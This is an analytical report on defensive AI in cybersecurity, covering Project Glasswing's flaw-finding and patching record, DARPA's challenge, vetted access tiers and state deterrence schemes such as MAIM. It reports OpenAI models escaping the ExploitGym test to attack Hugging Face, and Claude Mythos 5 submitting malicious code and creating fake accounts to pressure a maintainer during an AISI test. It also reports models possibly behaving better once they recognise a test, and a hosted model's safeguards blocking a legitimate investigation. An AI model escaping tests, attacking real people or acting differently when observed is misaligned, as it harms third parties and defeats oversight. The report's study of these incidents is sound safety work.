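A well-run company that uses AI to find flaws in its own software, and installs the fixes quickly, meets all five against ordinary criminals. A small hospital with old equipment fails the second. Even with the best flaw-finding model, it may wait months for a scanner's manufacturer to approve a change. Paying for technicians and replacement machines would probably protect it more than a better model.

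An engineered disease fails the second condition and possibly the third. More good AI systems would help only if governments had already built the filters, laboratories and factories needed to act on the systems' advice. Bengio's objection is strongest in this case, and LeCun's confidence has the least support.

A defensive AI cannot stop an offender from generating child abuse images at home, because he is not attacking another system and nobody else may lawfully enter his computer without a warrant. AI can help investigators recognise the images and trace them once he shares them, but by then he has already made them.

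## What has defensive AI achieved so far?

Defenders have used AI to find software flaws much faster than engineers can repair them. The biggest trial so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders before attackers could download a similar model. Attackers got one about five months later, when most of the flaws that outsiders can track were still unfixed.

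### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It believed that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

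The model found flaws that people had missed for decades. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

On 22 May, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that the project's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month, an average of about 200 each. The total includes only flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 flaws, of which 400 were high or critical.

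In October, Anthropic reported that it had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). More than 33,000 verified flaws, including some from its open-source scans, were high or critical, which is the figure comparable to the 10,000. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners to get their totals, and it expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate may be too high, because partners with a lot to report were probably more willing to answer.

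Neither total shows how many flaws the partners fixed. Mozilla reported that it found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. But companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair many of their own products quietly, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

### How many flaws did engineers fix?

Open-source software has code that anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flags possible flaws, and some of these go to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw and, if it is real, writes a report for the project's maintainers. But Anthropic sends most reports to the maintainers without that check (3,225 of the 5,087 they had received by 2 November). The maintainers then write and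 release a fix, which users still have to install.

| Date | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Late August | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and fixes appear in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. The November row comes directly from Anthropic (2026).

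The late-August row matters most because Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at about that time. The row comes from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), the security firm VulnCheck's review of the public records. Anthropic's summary listed 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed. Maintainers had repaired between 9 and 18 per cent of the flaws reported to them, depending on which count is right, and less than 2 per cent of everything the model had flagged. Garrity suspected careless record-keeping. Anthropic's practice of withholding a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends may also explain some of the gap.

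Nobody has published how many of those fixes users had installed, and Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be in wide use. For example, it found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the library, but every manufacturer that built the old version into a product has to send out an update, and every owner has to accept it.

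By November, Garrity was calling the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes in the ledger with 37,966 findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the 217 figure. The comparison is too harsh, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those findings and counted 629 fixes in its summary.

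VulnCheck also took about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that others were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate there as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. Cornelißen likewise concluded that some of VulnCheck's criticism is valid, but some depends on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support.

The criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent, so headline counts that use Claude's ratings are probably too high. Anthropic also reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but this includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Reports that skip this review can be much worse. Of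 34 that Anthropic's newer scanning service sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers had confirmed six as security flaws, all minor, and decided that 19 were not security flaws.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it traced to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. It may be, but a programme that fixed flaws before attackers found them would also result in few being exploited.

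### Why finding outran fixing

Maintainers have too little time to patch all the flaws reported to them. Anthropic found that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. By November it had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, or about 7.5 per project. A volunteer who spent two weeks on each, one after another, would need about 15 weeks to patch them all.

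Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The product ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic thinks these companies were faster mainly because they did not have to go through volunteers. So paid staff with authority over the code may matter more to a defender than early access to the best model.

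AI can write many of the patches, but people still have to check them. The firms 1Password and Veracode found that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for open-source work. If partners use all the credits, cash will make up less than 3 per cent of the $139 million total. Recipients can use credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but not to cover maintainers' living costs.

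### How long was the head start?

Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by 17 August and planned to release the weights about two weeks later, around 31 August. That gave the first partners 146 days, or nearly five months, plus a few weeks for those who had used the model before the announcement, while other defenders had less time.

| Defenders | When Anthropic announced their access | Days before GLM-5.3's weights |
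|---|---|---|
| First partners, about 50 | 7 April | About 146 |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | About 90 |
| Companies scanning their own code with Mythos 5 | 21 August | About 10 |
| Security teams in the expanded verification programme | 6 October | None |

Even 146 days is short by the standards of software repair. By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps it secret for 90 days so that the developer can fix it. If a fix comes sooner, the finder usually waits about 45 more days so that users can install it. Only flaws reported in the first eight weeks had the full 90 days before GLM-5.3 came out. A maintainer who heard about a flaw on 3 June would still have been within that period.

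Defenders could reasonably have hoped for more time before attackers could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend. If other closed models had kept to that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview in about November 2026. If open models had trailed those closed models by the four to seven months that AISI measured, attackers would have had no comparable model to download until at least March 2027. The open model GLM-5.3 arrived about six months before that, although it had caught up with Mythos Preview on only some tests.

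A closed rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared much sooner. On 30 April AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. The lead in hacking ability was disappearing, but OpenAI could still monitor and block attackers who used GPT-5.5.

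Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that Project Glasswing had given defenders a head start and that comparable models "have now arrived". Mozilla used the head start well, and other partners may have too, but most open-source projects had barely begun repairs when it ended after five months.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test whether AI could repair software flaws as well as find them. Teams built systems that had to do both without human help. *SoK* (2026), the first systematic study of the contest, describes it as the largest so far for such systems.

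For the final in August 2025, DARPA planted 70 flaws in open-source software with 54 million lines of code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 61 per cent of the total. No single system necessarily did as well. A patch took 45 minutes on average. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that computing cost $359,000, or about $152 for each successful task, such as a working patch.

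The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in programs written in Java and six in C. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the Java flaws but none of those in C. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but much of the software in operating systems and small devices is written in C, so the weakness would matter if it lasted.

The 45 minutes isn't comparable with the two weeks in Project Glasswing, because no maintainer had to accept the patch and no user had to install it. It does suggest that writing the patch is now only a small part of the wait. The winners, Team Atlanta, received $4 million. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced that anyone would be able to use the systems.

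### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A mathematical proof can show whether software still contains a particular kind of flaw, which engineers cannot know from repairing flaws one at a time. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026).

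Such a proof begins with an exact statement, for example that a program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The model then writes a step-by-step argument that the code always satisfies the statement. A separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Users can therefore rely on the proof without trusting Claude, as long as they trust the checker, which people can examine closely.

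Testing can't give the same assurance, because it can't cover every possible input, as a proof about memory errors would have to. An input of only 100 bytes, about as long as a short sentence, can take 256^100 different values, which is more than 10^240 and too many for any computer to try. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, automated tests had run one faulty line of code five million times without revealing its flaw. Mythos Preview found the flaw, which was 16 years old.

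The guarantee applies only under the conditions stated in what was proved. One of the proofs concerns a library for RISC-V chips, a family of processors with a freely available design. It shows that test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input is below a set size. The proof does not cover faults in the chip itself or later changes to the code.

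A program can also satisfy the statement and still be insecure in another way. Claude found a critical flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat that let outsiders gain administrator powers without logging in. The flaw was in the program's rules about who may do what, so a proof about memory errors would not have ruled it out. Proofs about code also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a fraudster.

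The saving in labour is still large. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls everything else), took 20 person-years. The comparison slightly overstates the newer work's saving, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel does everything its specification requires, a much stronger result than the RISC-V one. But defenders don't have to race attackers to find flaws that a library's proof rules out, so a proof can give them a more lasting advantage than a head start.

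### Vetted defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

Defenders often need a model to do things its developer wouldn't allow for strangers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had made its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. The model beat Mythos 5 on key tests, though test scores don't measure how many flaws its users have repaired.

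Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three levels since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to a break-in. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and goes to a small number of verified organisations.

Anthropic tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 with 50 tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user and 46 for a user with Defense Access. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. At that level, the main protection against a hostile customer is checking the customer's identity. A criminal who stole a verified tester's account would get the same help as the tester until Anthropic noticed.

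Since August, Anthropic has offered a safer arrangement for companies that only want their own code repaired. Mythos 5 scans the code through Claude Security, which lists flaws and suggests fixes but doesn't let customers instruct the model directly. A person must approve each patch. This suits routine repairs better than emergencies, when investigators don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

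The Hugging Face break-in was an emergency of that kind. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can build exploits. The models took tens of thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face and reached some datasets and credentials, according to Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026).

Safeguards on a hosted model blocked Hugging Face's investigation, so the defenders ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive records inside the company, which would have been a good reason to choose an open-weight model even if the safeguards had not interfered.

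Ng, an AI researcher who campaigns for open models, concludes that openness makes defence easier and so increases safety. The case supports the claim about defence, but it doesn't establish that openness increases safety, because attackers can also download GLM-5.2 and one successful investigation doesn't show what they do with it. A verified account might have prevented the refusal, but a company has to obtain one before the attack.

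Small teams are the least likely to have such an account. Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to organisations that a few companies approve. Z.ai had a model to promote, but its argument applies to the volunteers who were struggling with Anthropic's reports. Vetting can serve them if it is quick and free, and Anthropic does accept applications from open-source maintainers.

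### When a defender's own AI attacks

In the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, Claude Mythos 5, the model Anthropic was giving to Glasswing partners, also attacked a real target during a test by AISI. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted.

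AISI replayed the scenario to check whether the model had misunderstood. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. But when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So a defender can't rely on a model's stated views to predict what it will do during a task.

The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so it is weak evidence of how the model behaves for ordinary customers. It is more relevant to vetted defenders, who get a model with fewer safeguards because their work requires it. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

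Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included remarks that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising a test. Until researchers can separate this effect from real improvement, defenders have good reason to keep such models off the open internet and give them only the permissions a task needs.

### Outages from hurried repairs

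Fixing flaws faster also carries a risk, because a patch can break the system it protects. In November 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) suffered an outage in the same week as Microsoft 365, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

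One outage doesn't show that hurried patching does more harm than good, but the number of patches is rising. A recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. Suppose, for illustration, that each patch independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 50 patches a month would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one outage that month, and one that installs 500 would have about a 39 per cent chance.

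Engineers can reduce the damage from a faulty patch by installing it on a few machines first and waiting to see whether they fail. But each day they wait gives attackers another day to work out from the published fix what it repairs. How long a hospital or a power company should wait depends on whether an outage or a break-in would hurt people more, which it can't determine by using AI to find flaws faster.

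### Fraud and fake accounts

Evidence from outside computer security is thinner. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support the request. This is one success that the model's developer chose to publish, and we can't tell from it how many frauds the model missed or how many honest payments it delayed.

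Banks and governments have used older forms of AI against fraud for years. The US Treasury said in October 2024 that machine learning had helped it recover about $1 billion from cheque fraud in a year. It did not say how much it would have recovered with older methods, and detecting forged cheques does not show how well AI can defend against malicious AI.

Meta reported removing about a billion fake accounts from Facebook in the first three months of 2025. It estimated that about 3 per cent of Facebook's monthly users were still fake, which would be around 90 million accounts. These numbers are hard to interpret because many fake accounts are crude and automated, and a platform can remove millions of them without affecting a small, careful influence campaign.

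## What if the hostile developer is a state?

A state that builds AI to do harm controls the police and courts that would have to stop it. It can also shelter criminals whose victims live abroad. Other governments cannot simply send their police into such a state, but they can threaten it, inspect it if it agrees, or punish the people who work for it when they travel.

### National security exemptions

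Building such a system is often lawful in the country that builds it. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a private contractor that builds an attack system for a European army is as exempt as the army itself. The exemption ends if somebody later uses the system for another purpose, such as ordinary policing. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect their national security.

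Older laws on computer crime make similar allowances. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bars hacked companies from striking back, does not prohibit lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies. In Britain, a minister can protect intelligence officers from liability at home by authorising what they do abroad.

Governments have honest reasons for these exemptions, since publishing details of military systems would inform their enemies. But outsiders can't check whether a secret project is for defence or aggression. The laws of war still apply to military AI, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check that each new weapon is lawful. However, each state checks its own weapons, and the United States never joined the 1977 agreement.

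### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that states could restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

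Each state would fear that a rival with sole control of a superintelligence could quickly invent overwhelming weapons, and perhaps defences that made other countries' nuclear missiles useless. The rival might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies. Both dangers would be greatest during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their successors without human help and a small lead could grow very fast.

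A state would learn of a rival's project mainly by spying. Frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Spies and hackers could find out what happens inside, because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025).

The sabotage would begin quietly, for example with an agent who corrupts the training data. If that failed, a rival state could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. It could also block the supply of advanced chips. A government that expected all this would have little reason to spend heavily on the project.

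A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Say that a superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the attempt costs 20. Rivals notice the project in time with probability v, and their sabotage then works with probability s. The attempt is worth:

100 × (1 − v × s) − 20

With v and s both at 0.9, the attempt is worth −1, so the state does better not to try. If v falls to 0.7, the attempt is worth 17. These figures are invented, and the formula omits the fear that somebody else will get there first, which makes holding back less attractive.

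### Criticisms and replies

Many published criticisms amount to saying that v or s is too low. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but a better training method leaves no trace outside the building. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could provoke a mistaken attack, but reply that any race for superintelligence carries this danger and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. That is a fair answer to people who blame MAIM for the danger, but it doesn't make a rival's research easier to observe. Talks may help a little. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former American officials value AI safety talks with Beijing partly for what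 they reveal about China's progress.

Critics also say that MAIM's red lines, the points at which a state will act, are unclear. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists this as one of several ways MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, adds that states could not monitor the lines, and that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

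Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years to respond, and that vague threats can still deter. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. But a recursion would be hard to recognise from outside, because AI already assists with AI research and a rival would have to judge when humans had stopped meaningfully directing it.

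MIRI also doubts that sabotage could stop a project for long. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. An AI project could spread its work over many sites and keep copies of its weights elsewhere, so an attack on one data centre would destroy chips and delay the project, but the model would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project this way is slow, takes money from research and alerts rivals to the project's purpose.

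Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that even successful sabotage might not deter a state, because it loses its project whether it gives it up or has it destroyed. In the formula above, giving up saves the 20, but only if the state hasn't already spent it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still be useful if it slowed the project or pushed it towards less risky methods.

The objection about escalation is harder to answer. Rehman's group calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and fears that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the coercion comes from the state that seeks total dominance. They want rivals to agree on gradual steps and keep talking, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by striking first. That comparison became less reassuring when the United States and Israel went to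 war with Iran in February 2026, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

### Would the threat work on smaller projects?

MAIM offers very little protection against small malicious systems. A state agency that adapts a free model to attack power stations needs only a few servers. Satellite images would not reveal the project, and no rival state would see it as a threat to its own survival. Wiping the servers would achieve little if the agency had a backup.

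Deterring the largest projects may even encourage smaller ones. Scholars of nuclear strategy describe a "stability-instability paradox", in which two states confident of avoiding nuclear war feel freer to fight in lesser ways. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But in February 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years, so even if American threats have deterred an attack, they did not deter preparations for one.

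*Superintelligence Strategy* has a separate plan for stopping terrorists and other small groups, based on efforts to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and encourage AI companies to block malicious use. Protecting weights fits awkwardly with MAIM, which works best if foreign spies can get into AI companies. RAND's middle level of security, which should stop criminal syndicates but not the most capable states, might protect weights from small groups and still leave room for MAIM. But few companies would choose to stop there if they could afford better security, and a government that saw AI as vital to its defence would probably not let them.

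### What could inspectors count?

A verified agreement would let states check one another's projects without relying on spies. Large data centres suit inspection because they use so much electricity. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 100,000 such chips draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could compare a site's electricity supply with the chips its owner declared, and check both against the manufacturers' sales records. Power use would be much less help in finding a single server, which draws about as much as a home car charger.

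Inspectors might also check what the declared chips are doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training, while the developer keeps a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and compare the snapshots with the record.

If a state secretly used 1,000 chips out of 100,000 for another project, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used only eight, inspectors would have to check about 31,000 chips to have the same chance. Even finding one of the eight might not prove that the state was building an attack model, because one adapted from a programming assistant would look much like the original.

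Nuclear treaties work better than this partly because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a state has to make in specialised plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure these materials, and they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. But they missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

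Biological weapons are a closer analogy to small malicious models. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a stock is legal depends largely on its purpose. A laboratory can grow the same microbe to develop a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats.

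| Object of the agreement | What inspectors could count | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium, plutonium, centrifuges | Secret plants |
| Biological weapons | Laboratories, large fermenters | The purpose of the work, small laboratories |
| Large AI training runs | Chips, electricity, data centres | The model's purpose, methods that need fewer chips |
| Small malicious models | Very little | The model's existence, its purpose, the number of copies |

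An agreement on large training runs could be worth having because it would limit the most capable systems that states can build. But a state could comply fully and still use small models for sabotage, fraud or propaganda.

### Attribution, sanctions and indictments

When a state uses AI to cause harm, other governments can name it and punish those responsible. On 31 December 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, an organisation in Moscow, and its director, Valery Korovin. The Treasury said that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed and funded the centre's work. Its staff had used generative AI to produce disinformation about candidates in the 2024 American election, and spread it through a network of at least 100 websites, many of which imitated news outlets. They had built their own server for the AI tools so that foreign hosting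 companies could not block them, and the GRU helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed it.

The sanctions froze any property the centre had in the United States and banned Americans from doing business with it, but they did not shut down the network. In September 2025 the security firm Recorded Future reported that an operation it linked to the centre had added at least 200 websites since March. The operation was running altered versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own servers. Sanctions may have made it harder for the centre to pay helpers abroad, but they could not deprive it of a model its staff had already downloaded.

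Private servers also make it harder to identify the attacker, because no outside company holds logs like the ones Anthropic had of the 2025 espionage campaign. A government that accuses another state without such records risks being wrong or having to reveal its spies' methods to prove its claim.

Powerful states can also resist the penalties. In May 2026 Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* reported that the White House had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms, but for supplying satellite images that helped Iran to strike American forces. When the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* said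 that President Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping, made comments that seemed to equate American and Chinese actions in cyberspace. Such comments make it harder to shame China for those actions, because they treat them as normal.

Indictments mostly limit where the accused can travel. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with hacking during the 2016 election, and none has stood trial. But in July 2025 Italian police arrested Xu Zewei on his arrival in Milan. The United States accused him of hacking for Chinese intelligence, which he denied. Indictments therefore give agents who want to travel to Europe something to lose, though this may not deter the states that employ them.

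Senior officials are harder to prosecute. In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States jointly declared that respect for state officials' immunities was "of paramount importance", and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The declaration does not mention AI and creates no new immunity, but it suggests that the three governments would oppose an international trial of officials who ordered an AI attack.

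### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Some states shelter criminals without employing them, and a treaty could require those states to help prosecute them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. It requires members to outlaw hacking and making programs primarily for hacking, and to share electronic evidence. A member that refuses to extradite a suspect because he is its citizen must, on request, refer the case to its own prosecutors. But a government that approves of the suspect's work could make sure the prosecution fails.

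The convention is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counted three on 4 December 2026, along with 96 signatories. At a rate of three ratifications in just over 13 months, the fortieth would come in about 2040, though the pace may well increase. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reported that the Russian government planned to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. The United States has not signed.

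The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as signatories, but the convention's duties bind only states that have ratified it. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have done so. All three opted out of the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice, so a victim's government would have little recourse if they failed to cooperate. Qatar also opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It has its own law against child abuse material, but the convention would not bind it to help other countries in such cases.

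The convention does not need a special rule for AI because it is technologically neutral and already covers hacking with a malicious AI, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Some governments still want to add AI offences, in a protocol that a UN meeting will discuss in January 2027. China proposes to outlaw the deliberate use of AI to spread false information. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI along with extremism, public disorder and offences about "historical content". It would also keep any other intentional unlawful act criminalised if it is committed through a computer system and causes substantial harm.

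Both drafts could help a government pursue its critics abroad, since that government would decide what counted as false or extremist. The European Union and Britain want evidence of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences, which seems the better approach. Neither the convention nor these proposals would stop a state from building malicious AI for its own use.

### Keeping such tools from terrorists

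Rival states have a common interest in keeping powerful malicious AI away from terrorists, who might attack any of them. They acted on a similar interest in 2004, when the UN Security Council, including the United States, Russia and China, voted unanimously for Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

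The closest step in 2026 came in September, when the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). American officials also wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that AI companies in both countries should police themselves and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*.

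An alert channel between the US and China could be useful even if the two governments distrust each other. Suppose that criminals in a third country use hacked Chinese servers to attack an American power company. The attack might look like Beijing's work, and a quick message from Beijing could help prevent American retaliation against the wrong country. But the message would have to be believable, and a state that had launched the attack itself would also deny it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as one of the main obstacles to the channel.

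In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in control of military decisions that involve AI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but a human officer can still order a malicious system to attack a hospital. Bessent's wording would also allow autonomous attacks that a government considers minor.

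The September announcements do not mention terrorists or the release of model weights. Terrorists are much more likely to download a model than to train one, and Chinese companies publish most of the strongest free models. An agreement on which abilities companies should test for or remove before publishing a model would therefore do more to keep dangerous models from terrorists than a hotline that governments use after an attack.

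## What limits the damage once a malicious system is running?

Some hostile developers will get past every check, law and threat described so far. Once their systems are running, the damage depends mostly on how well the targets protect themselves, how fast victims recover, and who pays for the losses.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe harm as a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI policy concentrates on the first two steps. The paper calls measures that act on the other three "adaptation", a term borrowed from climate policy, where governments build flood defences as well as cutting emissions.

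They think adaptation will matter more as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If the trend continues, a government that relied only on overseeing developers would eventually have to oversee private citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable.

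They divide adaptation into three kinds:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example by denying attackers something they need or by threatening punishment.
- Defence accepts that someone will attack, and makes the attack less likely to succeed.
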